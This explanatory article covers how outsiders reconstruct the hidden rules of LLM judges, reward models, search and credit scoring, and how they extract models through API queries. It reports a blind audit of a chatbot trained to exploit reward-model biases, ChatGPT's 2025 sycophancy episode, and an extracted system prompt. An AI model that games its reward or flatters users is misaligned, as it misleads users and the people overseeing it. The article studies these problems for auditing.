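Reasoning can cost more than the rest of the query. If Astra generates another 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the price per query rises from 3.5 to 13.5 cents. Batch processing can reduce the cost if the customer is willing to wait longer for results. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, lists batch prices at half the standard rate. A company that sells a judge as a service may charge more than the underlying model costs. The estimates also exclude the cost of writing the edits. They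 assume that the judge stays the same and treats the auditor like any other customer.

If each query takes five seconds and the auditor can run 20 at a time, the 1,566 queries take less than seven minutes and the 373,000 take about 26 hours. By comparison, 1,566 searches from a single account would take about 12 days with the 11-minute gaps that Hannák and colleagues left between searches.

Advertising audits are also much more expensive to repeat. Imana and colleagues put the budget at $50 per ad campaign, so each comparison between a pair of ads costs $100. In 2023, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed that platforms let auditors query their relevance-scoring algorithms directly, with random noise added to the results to protect users' privacy. They estimated that the noise would roughly quadruple the number of samples an auditor needs.

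## Can different rules produce the same grades?

More queries reduce the effect of chance, but they can't distinguish two rules that give the same grade to every answer the auditor sends. Suppose the auditor has narrowed a judge's rule down to two candidates. Rule A gives 2 points for citations, and rule B gives 1 point for citations and 1 for headings.

| The answer has | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
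| Citations and headings | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Citations only | 2 | 1 |
| Headings only | 0 | 1 |

A grading rule is identifiable if no other candidate rule would give the same grades on all the available inputs. If an auditor only tests answers from a chatbot that always uses citations and headings together, a rule that rewards citations and a rule that rewards headings will both fit the grades perfectly, even after a million queries. Neither rule is therefore identifiable from the chatbot's own answers, but one answer with citations and no headings would show which rule the evaluator uses.

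Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) studied a similar problem in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. They fine-tuned 100 versions of a small Qwen model, half of them on data that included politics, and tried to use the models' answers to tell the two groups apart. Questions about politics worked much better than questions on topics that none of the models had trained on. The researchers also proved that, with enough example models, the risk of doing no better than guessing shrinks exponentially as the number of queries grows, but only if some of the queries are relevant to the difference between the groups.

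The same logic applies to the judge. If 1 in 100 of the chatbot's answers has citations without headings or headings without citations, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance. If the chatbot never writes such answers, a larger sample won't include any either.

### When a few queries are enough

Under ideal conditions, an auditor can recover a whole grading rule very quickly. Suppose a judge's score is a simple sum, with no randomness:

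$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the answer has attribute $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the number of points for that attribute, and $b$ is the score of an answer with none of them. Each query gives one equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough. With three attributes, the auditor needs four answers. If an answer with none of the attributes scores 1, one that is only correct scores 6, one that is only courteous scores 3, and one that only has citations scores 2, then the attributes are worth 5, 2 and 1 points. An answer with all three will score 9.

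"Suitable" means no equation follows from the others. If every answer has both citations and headings, or neither, only the sum of the two weights, 2, can be worked out from the grades. Rules A and B both have this sum, and so does a rule that gives 3 points for citations and subtracts 1 for headings.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this idea to copy simple models of the kind companies offered online. One common type, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function. The researchers reversed the conversion and solved the resulting equations. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same verdict as the originals on every input they tried. They also copied a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits. It had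 65 unknown numbers for each of the ten digits, and the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The researchers had trained this model themselves but could access it only by sending queries.

Evaluators of text rarely meet these conditions. They may round their scores or return only a verdict, and the auditor may not know which attributes matter or how they combine.

### Rounded scores and bare verdicts

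Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, but rounding to two or three places weakened it. LLM judges often give whole numbers, which lose much more detail. Suppose headings add 0.3 points and citations add 0.4 before rounding. An answer worth 5.0 will get a 5 with either of them, so neither seems to matter. To tell them apart, the auditor needs an answer worth about 5.15, which stays at 5 with headings but rises to 6 with citations.

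When a service returns only a verdict, such as pass or fail, the auditor has to look for borderline cases. One method changes an input little by little until the verdict flips. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this method for the simple models that had taken 41. Another method alternates between training a copy and querying the inputs the copy is least certain about. After an average of 827 queries, the copies matched more than 99 percent of the original models' verdicts.

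Some differences between rules never show in the grades. Two standard kinds of classifier, softmax and one-vs-rest, calculate probabilities differently, but both choose the category with the highest weighted sum. Someone who sees only the chosen category can never tell which kind of classifier chose it.

Reward models with different scores can also give the same pairwise verdicts, because these verdicts depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ that is the same for every response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the score from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y)+c(x)$ but leaves the verdicts unchanged. For example, one reward model might give two poems 8 and 7 and two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, while another gives the poems 2 and 1 and the tax answers 8 and 7. Their pairwise verdicts would be identical, even though only the first model scores the poems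 above the tax answers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this holds for rankings of any length, and that the usual kind of training would produce the same ideal chatbot from both reward models. The hidden amount does matter to an owner who publishes only answers that score above 5. It can also matter when tasks vary in length, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows. An agent that earns 1 point per step should continue as long as possible, while one that loses 1 point per step should finish quickly. Yet comparing stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps would give the same results for both.

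With pairwise verdicts, even the test that distinguishes rule A from rule B takes more care. An answer with only citations beats an answer with neither attribute under both rules. The auditor has to compare the citations-only answer with one that has both attributes, because the citations-only answer ties under rule A and loses under rule B.

A yes/no answer also gives the auditor little information. In the worst case, it eliminates at most half of the remaining candidate rules, so identifying one of $2^k$ rules with certainty takes at least $k$ answers. If each of 20 attributes might or might not count, there are about a million possible rules, and the auditor needs at least 20 answers. Reaching this minimum requires queries that split the candidates evenly, and such queries may not exist. If a judge passes only one secret phrase out of a million possible phrases, each wrong guess eliminates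 a single candidate, and the search could take almost a million queries.

### Unknown attributes and interactions

Amazon's service could also sort numerical inputs into ranges before using them, without revealing the boundaries between ranges. Tramèr and colleagues found the boundaries by varying one number at a time and noting where the output jumped. For a model that predicted people's incomes, finding the boundaries and the weights took 1,485 queries. But they had a list of the model's inputs, and nobody has one for an LLM judge that reads essays.

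In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, meant to cover as much as possible. For 19 of the judges, they then estimated how much weight each attribute had in the judge's overall choices. The resulting formulas predicted about 82 percent of those choices.

The researchers got very similar weights from different halves of the data, so the weights weren't flukes. But the weight on clarity could still be due to something that correlates with clarity and is missing from the list. Cao and colleagues write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

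Their results include two descriptions that fit almost equally well. Formulas based on each judge's own view of the attributes were right 82.2 percent of the time, and formulas that used the same attribute comparisons for every judge, with different weights, were right 82.0 percent of the time. Even when two judges agreed on every attribute on which both had a clear view, with at least 20 such attributes per case, they chose different winners in 14.5 percent of cases. They may have weighed the attributes differently, or their choices may have depended on something outside the list.

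These formulas also assume that each attribute adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A judge might instead give 2 points for citations only if the answer is correct. If every combination of attributes can have its own score, the auditor has to test them all, which means 8 combinations for three attributes and more than a million for twenty. If the auditor assumes that attributes interact only in pairs, twenty attributes require 211 queries.

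Detailed outputs can make interactions easier to find. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. The company BigML returned a confidence value with each result, which often showed which branch of the tree an input had reached. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and checked whether the input reached a new branch. They recovered a tree with 26 end points in 1,150 queries and one with 318 in 29,609. A judge that returns only a whole number from 1 to 10 gives far less information.

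An auditor who could submit every possible input would need no assumptions. Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that submitting every input would reveal the exact behaviour of any system without randomness. But this is impossible for text, since even two-token answers can number 65 billion.

### The same principles, different verdicts

Even if the auditor recovers a readable list of principles, different graders may apply it differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using response pairs from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen the better response. Six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each used Inverse Constitutional AI to derive principles from each of the three datasets, and the researchers kept 30 principles from each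 of the 18 combinations.

They then used each list in several ways to predict people's choices in new pairs. In one, an LLM judge read the whole list and picked a response. In another, a language model applied each principle separately, and the response favoured by more principles won. These two methods picked the same response only 73.4 percent of the time. Like the rubric for the directions to campus, the lists don't specify which principles take priority when they conflict, so an LLM judge might weight some more heavily than others, while a majority vote counts them all equally.

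The researchers also refined the principles. They dropped those that rarely applied or often failed, and had a language model rewrite borderline ones based on where they had worked and where they hadn't. Many of the refined principles included exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the user asks for brevity. Agreement between the LLM judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4 percent. The table shows how often each method matched people's choices, averaged over the 18 combinations.

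| How the principles were applied | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

With the refined principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote were almost equally accurate but disagreed on 21.6 percent of pairs. One of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the judge alone was right on about 11 percent of all pairs and the vote alone on about 10 percent. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either as a description of how people choose.

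Clifford and colleagues also tested whether different models understand a principle in the same way, by having all six models apply ten principles from each model. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72 percent of the time for the original principles and 73 percent for the refined ones. When the same model applied the original principles twice, it agreed with itself 81 percent of the time. A single model's inconsistency is therefore large enough to account for most of the disagreement between models. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average. It agreed with the others only 65 to 67 percent of the time on the original principles, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other 80 percent of the time.

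Even an exact decision rule can give very different results when people apply the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used comparisons in which people had rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also chosen an overall winner. Their rule picked the response that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Applied to a rater's own scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. Applied to the average scores of three other raters, it contradicted the original rater's choice in 28.8 percent.

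Very different lists can also be about equally accurate. On PRISM, principles from DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7 percent of people's choices and principles from GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0 percent. The DeepSeek list included understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the GPT-4o-mini list included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their accuracy was so close, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The similar accuracy may also mean that neither list mattered much. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o principles derived from people's choices, its accuracy didn't improve.

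### Is a rule that predicts well good enough?

If two rules give the same grades, it may seem pointless to ask which one is real. Whether it matters depends on what the rule is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition precisely for reward functions:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

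Here $f(R)$ is the data that a rule $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ is whatever someone wants to work out from the rule. If every rule that fits the data gives the same $g(R)$, it doesn't matter which one is correct.

Forecasting grades usually meets this condition. As long as the chatbot keeps using citations and headings together, rules A and B predict the same score for every answer. A developer can use either rule to predict how next month's answers will score or to choose which of ten drafts to submit.

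The forecast can fail when the answers change. If the developer removes the headings to save space, rule A gives a score of 2 and rule B gives 1. Training a chatbot to earn higher grades makes such changes likely, because it rewards any new kind of answer that scores well. An auditor can allow for this by keeping every rule that fits the known grades and making a prediction only when they all give the same score.

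Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 human raters. For each rater, they began with nearly every possible set of weights for the three criteria, then used up to four of the rater's past choices to rule some out. For two raters, no weights were left, so a weighted sum couldn't explain even those few choices. For the others, the method made 110 predictions in cases where each response was better on at least one criterion. Among the 106 with a clear winner, 15 percent were wrong, compared with 0.7 percent when one response was at least as good on every criterion. The remaining rules can therefore agree and still be wrong, since the rater's real rule may not be a weighted sum.

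To correct a judge's grading rule, its owner has to know which rule the judge follows. Suppose the owner decides that headings shouldn't count and subtracts a point from every answer that has them. If the judge follows rule B, this solves the problem. If it follows rule A, headings never counted, and the correction introduces a penalty for them.

Predictions can improve while the weights move further from the right ones. Cao and colleagues gave four judges rubrics made up of the six attributes that best explained a set of reference choices. All four judges agreed with the reference choices more often. For three, the weights inferred from their verdicts also moved closer to the weights that fitted the reference choices. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose from 63.8 to 66.8 percent, but the similarity between the weights fell from 58.9 to 54.2 percent.

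Cen and Alur note that black-box audits can't reveal what a system's developers intended. Even if an auditor proves that a judge follows rule B, the owner may have written the preference for headings into the rubric, or the language model may have picked it up in training without anyone noticing. The grades would be the same in both cases, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as the rubric or the training records.

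## How good were outsiders' guesses when the real rules came out?

Outsiders can rarely check a reconstruction against the owner's records. They can partly do so for Google Search, Twitter and the German credit agency SCHUFA, because a leak, court testimony or the company itself has since revealed some of the rules. The formula behind COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, is still secret, but two groups studied the same data and reached different conclusions about it.

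### Clicks on Google

Specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), who try to get websites to rank higher, have been guessing at Google's rules for more than two decades. Many of their studies collect thousands of results pages and calculate which page attributes correlate with high rankings. Such studies are weak evidence about whether clicks affect rankings, because a page at the top gets more clicks regardless of why it ranks there.

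A few specialists tried experiments instead. In 2014 Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a particular phrase and click on his blog in the results. The blog rose from seventh place to first within hours. This was a single trial with no control page, and the burst of attention could have helped the blog in some other way. Google representatives repeatedly denied that the company used clicks like this.

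In 2023, testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google contradicted them. It revealed a ranking factor called Navboost, which uses searchers' clicks to move results up, The Verge reports. Then, in March 2024, an automated account published thousands of internal Google documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. SparkToro (2024), Fishkin's company, drew public attention to them that May. The documents describe more than 14,000 attributes, according to ProMarket. Google confirmed that the documents were authentic but said some might be outdated or incomplete. Search Engine Land's *HUGE Google Search document leak reveals inner workings of ranking algorithm* says they cover clicks, links and data from Google's Chrome browser, among other information.

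The specialists who suspected clicks were therefore right, and Google's denials were at best misleading. The testimony is better evidence for this than the leak. As SparkToro acknowledges, the leaked documents don't prove which attributes Google uses for ranking, and they don't give any weights. They couldn't confirm or refute, for example, an SEO study's estimate that links count twice as much as page titles.

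The leak also shows how much the specialists could have missed. Popular lists of Google's ranking factors had about 200 entries, compared with the 14,000 attributes in the leak. Many of those attributes may have nothing to do with ranking. An outsider would have to check about 98 million pairs to test them all for two-way interactions.

### Twitter published its code but not its model

Before Twitter released any code, outsiders audited its feed by comparing it with a chronological one. *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021) did this with eight sock-puppet accounts. About half of the posts in the chronological timelines linked to other websites, compared with fewer than a fifth in the algorithmic timelines. The algorithm also showed posts from more accounts.

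On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code. The system picks about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows, as igorbrigadir, in *awesome-twitter-algo*, explains. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the system combines the estimates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

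Here $p_k$ is the probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is a fixed multiplier. Twitter listed the multipliers in a file dated 5 April 2023. A like counted 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5 and a report for breaking the rules −369. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply would get 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 from these two reactions, compared with 0.10 for a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply.

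The sock-puppet audit could not have found this formula, because it recorded which posts appeared, not how the system scored them. The formula also doesn't explain the audit's findings. A neural network that had learned that people seldom reply to posts with links would rank those posts lower, even if no programmer had written a rule about links. Outsiders couldn't check this because Twitter withheld the network's weights and training data. The code was also two years newer than the audit. One finding does have a plausible counterpart in the code, which limits consecutive posts by the same author and so makes room for more accounts.

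Even people who could read the code misunderstood parts of it. Social Media Today repeated a summary from the day after the release in which likes boosted a post 30-fold and retweets 20-fold. Those numbers came from an earlier, simpler stage that helps pick candidate posts. In the final formula, a retweet counts twice as much as a like. Other readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reports that the code didn't show how Twitter used it. Like an attribute in Google's documents, the label proved that the company recorded something but not that it affected the ranking.

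Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then, had written in a post quoted by Gorilla Sun that the release should let outsiders work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The release did not meet that standard. Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that it lacked key parameters, lists of features and model weights. The company, now called X, has since published newer code, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 gaps in it.

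### COMPAS: two readings of one secret formula

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It produces a raw score and converts it to a number from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

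They made two claims that people often confuse. The first was that COMPAS had mistakenly labelled 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The second, which was closer to a reconstruction of the formula, was that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score in a regression that controlled for age, sex, and earlier and later crimes.

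Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. It argued that the scores predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race, according to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020). This doesn't contradict ProPublica's first claim, because a high-risk label can be equally accurate in two groups and still be wrongly given to more people in one of them. Suppose there are two groups of 100, and in each group 60 percent of people labelled high risk reoffend, as do 30 percent of those labelled low risk. If 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second are labelled high risk, then 24 of the 52 people who don't reoffend in the first group had that label (46 percent), compared with 12 of 61 in the second (20 percent).

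ProPublica's second claim does depend on how COMPAS works. Rudin, Wang and Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this claim rested on a wrong guess about age. Northpointe's documentation describes each raw score as a sum of terms for the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and several subscales built from a questionnaire. The researchers had no answers for the subscales on work, education and drug use, so in an ordinary regression the effects of the missing answers could have appeared as effects of age.

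They looked at the lowest scores instead. A person with no criminal past, whose first arrest is the current one, should get nothing from the subscales and the smallest possible amount from age at first arrest, so the rest of their score is the effect of age. Everyone else of the same age should score higher. On a chart of scores against age, the bottom edge of the points should therefore show the age term, even though most of the questionnaire is missing. If the documentation were right, that edge would be a straight line.

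The edge was curved, with the general score falling by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Ageing from 20 to 30 would lower the score by 0.56, compared with 0.21 for ageing from 55 to 65. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three broad age groups, so its regression treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. Because race and age were correlated in the data, part of the age effect that the groups missed could have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

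Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the rest from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This weakens ProPublica's second claim but not the first. The researchers also found that a score based on age alone would be just as unfair by ProPublica's definition.

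The researchers' own reconstruction has large gaps. Data from only about 100 people determined the age curve for the general score. The reconstruction also assumes that, at nearly every age, someone in the data had the lowest possible result on every subscale. The researchers couldn't check this for the subscales they lacked. After they removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in scores. The missing answers or errors in the scores could explain the rest.

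Nobody outside the company can say how close the guesses came, because the formula is still a trade secret, as Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion* notes. The company, since renamed Equivant, disputed another common belief about COMPAS in 2018, saying that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess a defendant's needs. The clearest lesson is that a mistake can last for years. ProPublica's data became a standard test case, yet according to Rudin and colleagues, nobody had reported the curved age effect before they did, nearly four years later.

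### SCHUFA and the donated credit reports

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, and its scores can decide who gets a loan or a mobile phone contract. In 2018 two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, started OpenSCHUFA to work out how SCHUFA calculates its scores. They asked people to request their own credit reports and donate copies. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* explains that they also asked donors for details such as age, gender, income and number of moves in the past two years.

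About 30,000 people requested their reports through the project, and about 3,000 donated them, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018). The donors were volunteers, and the data journalists who analysed the reports stressed that the sample wasn't representative. After new European data protection rules took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA put much less information in the reports, and the project could no longer use them. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports that SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers.

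The project reported that age, sex and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, but it didn't recover the formula or report how much each factor mattered or how they combined. It also found that people with no debts or missed payments on record could still have poor scores, and that two versions of the same score could differ by up to 10 percent for one person.

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score with a published formula. The formula adds up points from twelve criteria, each with a fixed range, to give a total between 100 and 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the ranges, and their maximums add up to 999. SCHUFA has described the older scores in general terms, without a formula. The table compares the new formula and the older descriptions with what OpenSCHUFA reported.

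| Attribute | OpenSCHUFA, 2018 | Older scores, as SCHUFA describes them | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Seems to matter | Date of birth can count | Not a criterion |
| Sex | Seems to matter | Not mentioned | Not a criterion |
| Moving house | Seems to matter | Number and dates of addresses can count | Years at current address, up to 94 points |
| Credit checks by companies | Not among the main findings | 40 percent of the bank score | Two criteria, up to 216 points |
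| Confirmed identity | Not among the main findings | Can count | 38 points |

OpenSCHUFA was right about moving and, for the older scores, probably about age. Its finding about sex may have reflected some other difference between the men and women who donated their data. Its biggest omission was credit checks, the enquiries that companies send to SCHUFA about a customer. SCHUFA says that these made up 40 percent of its existing bank score and that it halved their weight in the new one. The published points support the halving, since credit checks account for 216 of 999 points, or about 22 percent.

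An outsider can find a real pattern and still infer the wrong rule from it, as the example of age shows. The new score doesn't use date of birth, but it gives up to 69 points for an old bank account, 81 for an old credit card and 94 for many years at the same address. A 22-year-old can't have held a credit card for 15 years. An outsider with donated reports would therefore find that young people score lower, and might well conclude that the formula contains age.

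The address rule also differs from the one OpenSCHUFA's questions could have revealed. Someone who has lived in the same place for less than seven months gets 0 points. According to SCHUFA, this rises to 6 points after seven months, 63 in the tenth year and 94 after 20 years. Someone who moves after eight months therefore loses 6 points, while someone who moves after 20 years loses 94. A count of recent moves would not show this difference, because it would go up by one for both.

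The formula OpenSCHUFA studied is still secret, because SCHUFA published only its replacement. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch from the older scores, so a bank can still reject someone based on a secret formula. In 2026 SCHUFA reported that about a quarter of the companies that had used the older scores had adopted the new one, and it expected about half to do so by the end of the year.

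Publishing the formula hasn't ended the confusion either. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes people whose rating dropped after the change and who couldn't find out why. The federation chose striking complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. These people would have needed both the old and new formulas to explain the drop, and SCHUFA has published only one.

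### What the outsiders got right

Outsiders were best at detecting that a factor mattered. They correctly guessed that clicks and moving house did, despite poor data and, in Google's case, the company's denials. They were less reliable at identifying the cause, because an attribute they could see, such as age or race, may have been a proxy for one they couldn't.

Only the COMPAS study measured a specific term in a formula, and it depended on the company's own description of how the terms fit together. No outsider predicted Google's rankings or SCHUFA's scores well enough to replace the original, and none stated a complete rule. Most of the disclosures didn't state one either. Google's leak is a list of things that might matter, and Twitter's code contains a formula whose most important inputs come from a missing model. Both usually lack a number to check a measured effect against.

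### Planting a rule and trying to find it

Researchers can get around this problem by building an evaluator whose rule they know. They might train a reward model to prefer answers with citations, or write that preference into an LLM judge's secret rubric. Another team then tries to discover the rule from queries alone, and the researchers compare its findings with the real rule at all four levels of reconstruction.

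The researchers first have to check that the evaluator follows the planted rule, since evaluators don't always follow their rubrics. They should also include some evaluators with nothing planted. If a team reports hidden preferences in eight of ten altered evaluators but also in six of ten unaltered ones, its method may be reporting preferences whether or not they exist. Some of those six could be genuine, though, because every language model has preferences of its own. Paired edits on new prompts can help separate these from false alarms.

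Inverse Constitutional AI's arbitrary rules about cats and ice cream and the artificial biases that Wang and colleagues planted in a reward model were both tests of this kind. In both cases, the people who planted the rules also ran the search, so a blind test is more convincing. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a chatbot instead of an evaluator. They trained it to do whatever it believed reward models wrongly favour, such as putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Four teams who didn't know this tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send queries failed. This suggests that having only black-box access makes the task harder, but the evidence is thin because only one team was limited in this way.

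Planted rules are usually easier to find than natural ones. They tend to be strong, because a researcher wants to be sure the training worked. Detecting a judge's preference for answers with citations takes about a dozen paired edits if the judge chooses them 90 percent of the time, but about 4,900 if it chooses them 52 percent of the time. A planted rule also fits in a sentence, so there is a right answer to find, whereas a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices may have no short rule at all. Teams in planted-rule tests also know that there is probably something to find, while SEO specialists had to decide whether to believe Google's denials.

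Researchers could make the tests harder by copying what went wrong in the real cases. To imitate SCHUFA, they could reward only citations, supply sample answers in which citations nearly always come with headings, and count how many teams wrongly conclude that headings are rewarded. To imitate Google, they could plant a dozen weak preferences that interact, and have the evaluator's owner deny one of them. Even then, success would show only that a method can find rules like the planted ones. Failure would be easier to interpret, because a method that misses a strong, simple rule in a test is unlikely to find a weak, complicated one in a commercial judge.

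## What if the evaluator is out of reach, changes, or treats auditors differently?

The team that failed to find the chatbot's hidden objective could at least query the system it was studying. Outsiders generally can't query the reward models behind the best-known chatbots. They can only study the finished chatbots and try to infer what reward would have produced their behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and produces behaviour.

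### Comparing a chatbot before and after training

The formula that turned the difference between Gemma and Llama into a reward also works for a single chatbot before and after training. Suppose training raises the probability of "I'm not sure" from 2 to 6 percent and lowers that of "Definitely" from 10 to 5 percent. The reward for "I'm not sure" is then higher by $\beta$ × (ln 3 − ln 0.5), or about 1.79$\beta$. The constant $\beta$ measures how strongly the developer discouraged the chatbot from changing. An outsider who doesn't know $\beta$ can't tell whether the difference is 0.18 points ($\beta$ = 0.1) or 1.8 ($\beta$ = 1).

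*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* also reports a test of this approach on a planted preference. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, then tried several formulas for recovering those words from the change in probabilities. The formula that gives more weight to likely tokens worked best. The test shows that the method can detect a change in a model's values, but the researchers trained the model on the words directly, without a reward model.

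The formula is exact only if training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates. It also requires token probabilities from the chatbot just before and after reinforcement learning, and companies rarely offer access to the earlier version.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, developed a method that needs only text from the two versions. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained chatbot and four from the earlier version. A new network gives each response a score, and they train it to pick out the trained chatbot's response:

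$$P(\text{response } i \text{ came from the trained chatbot}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

If the network gives the right response a score of 2 and each of the other four a 0, this probability is 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. The scores that best separate the two versions also estimate the reward that turned one version into the other.

The researchers tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with each of five known reward models. The reconstructed rewards agreed with the originals on 84 to 88 percent of pairs, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. When they trained a fresh copy of the earlier model with a reconstructed reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 percent of the time, close to an even split. The best results took about 50,000 pairs of responses. With 5,000, the rank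 correlation was 0.79.

An outsider owns the reconstruction, so they can look inside it, which isn't possible with the original. Beigi and colleagues broke their reconstructed rewards into thousands of features and looked for ones that were unusually active in bad answers with high scores. In a test on length, they found 22 such features, covering wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. But this step requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for finding problems nobody has noticed.

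### Many rewards fit the same chatbot

An earlier experiment shows how incomplete these reconstructions can be. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make two small language models less toxic, then inferred a reward from toxic text and the trained models' non-toxic text. On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one.

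These figures are slightly higher than the original reward model's accuracy. A perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes, so the figures measure how well the reconstruction detects toxicity rather than how closely it matches the original.

The researchers saved a version of the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight versions for the smaller model classified the sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences large rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for an auditor, who can't tell from the chatbot's behaviour which version is right.

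Both experiments used fairly small models, and the researchers had the "before" version because they did the training themselves. Someone studying a commercial chatbot would probably have to use a different model as the starting point. The reconstruction would then reflect every difference between the two models, such as which documents each company collected, not just the reward model's effect.

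### What users got wrong about GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT users had an unusual chance to see a change in a leading company's reward. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. Willison (2025) shared an example in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius".

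Someone had extracted ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, both before and after OpenAI tried to fix the model's flattery. Willison published a comparison of the two versions on 29 April. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had also posted that the original system message had unintended effects. The obvious conclusion was that the old instruction had caused the flattery, and the next day Willison wrote that he had decided to believe this "in the absence of a denial".

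OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The model update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

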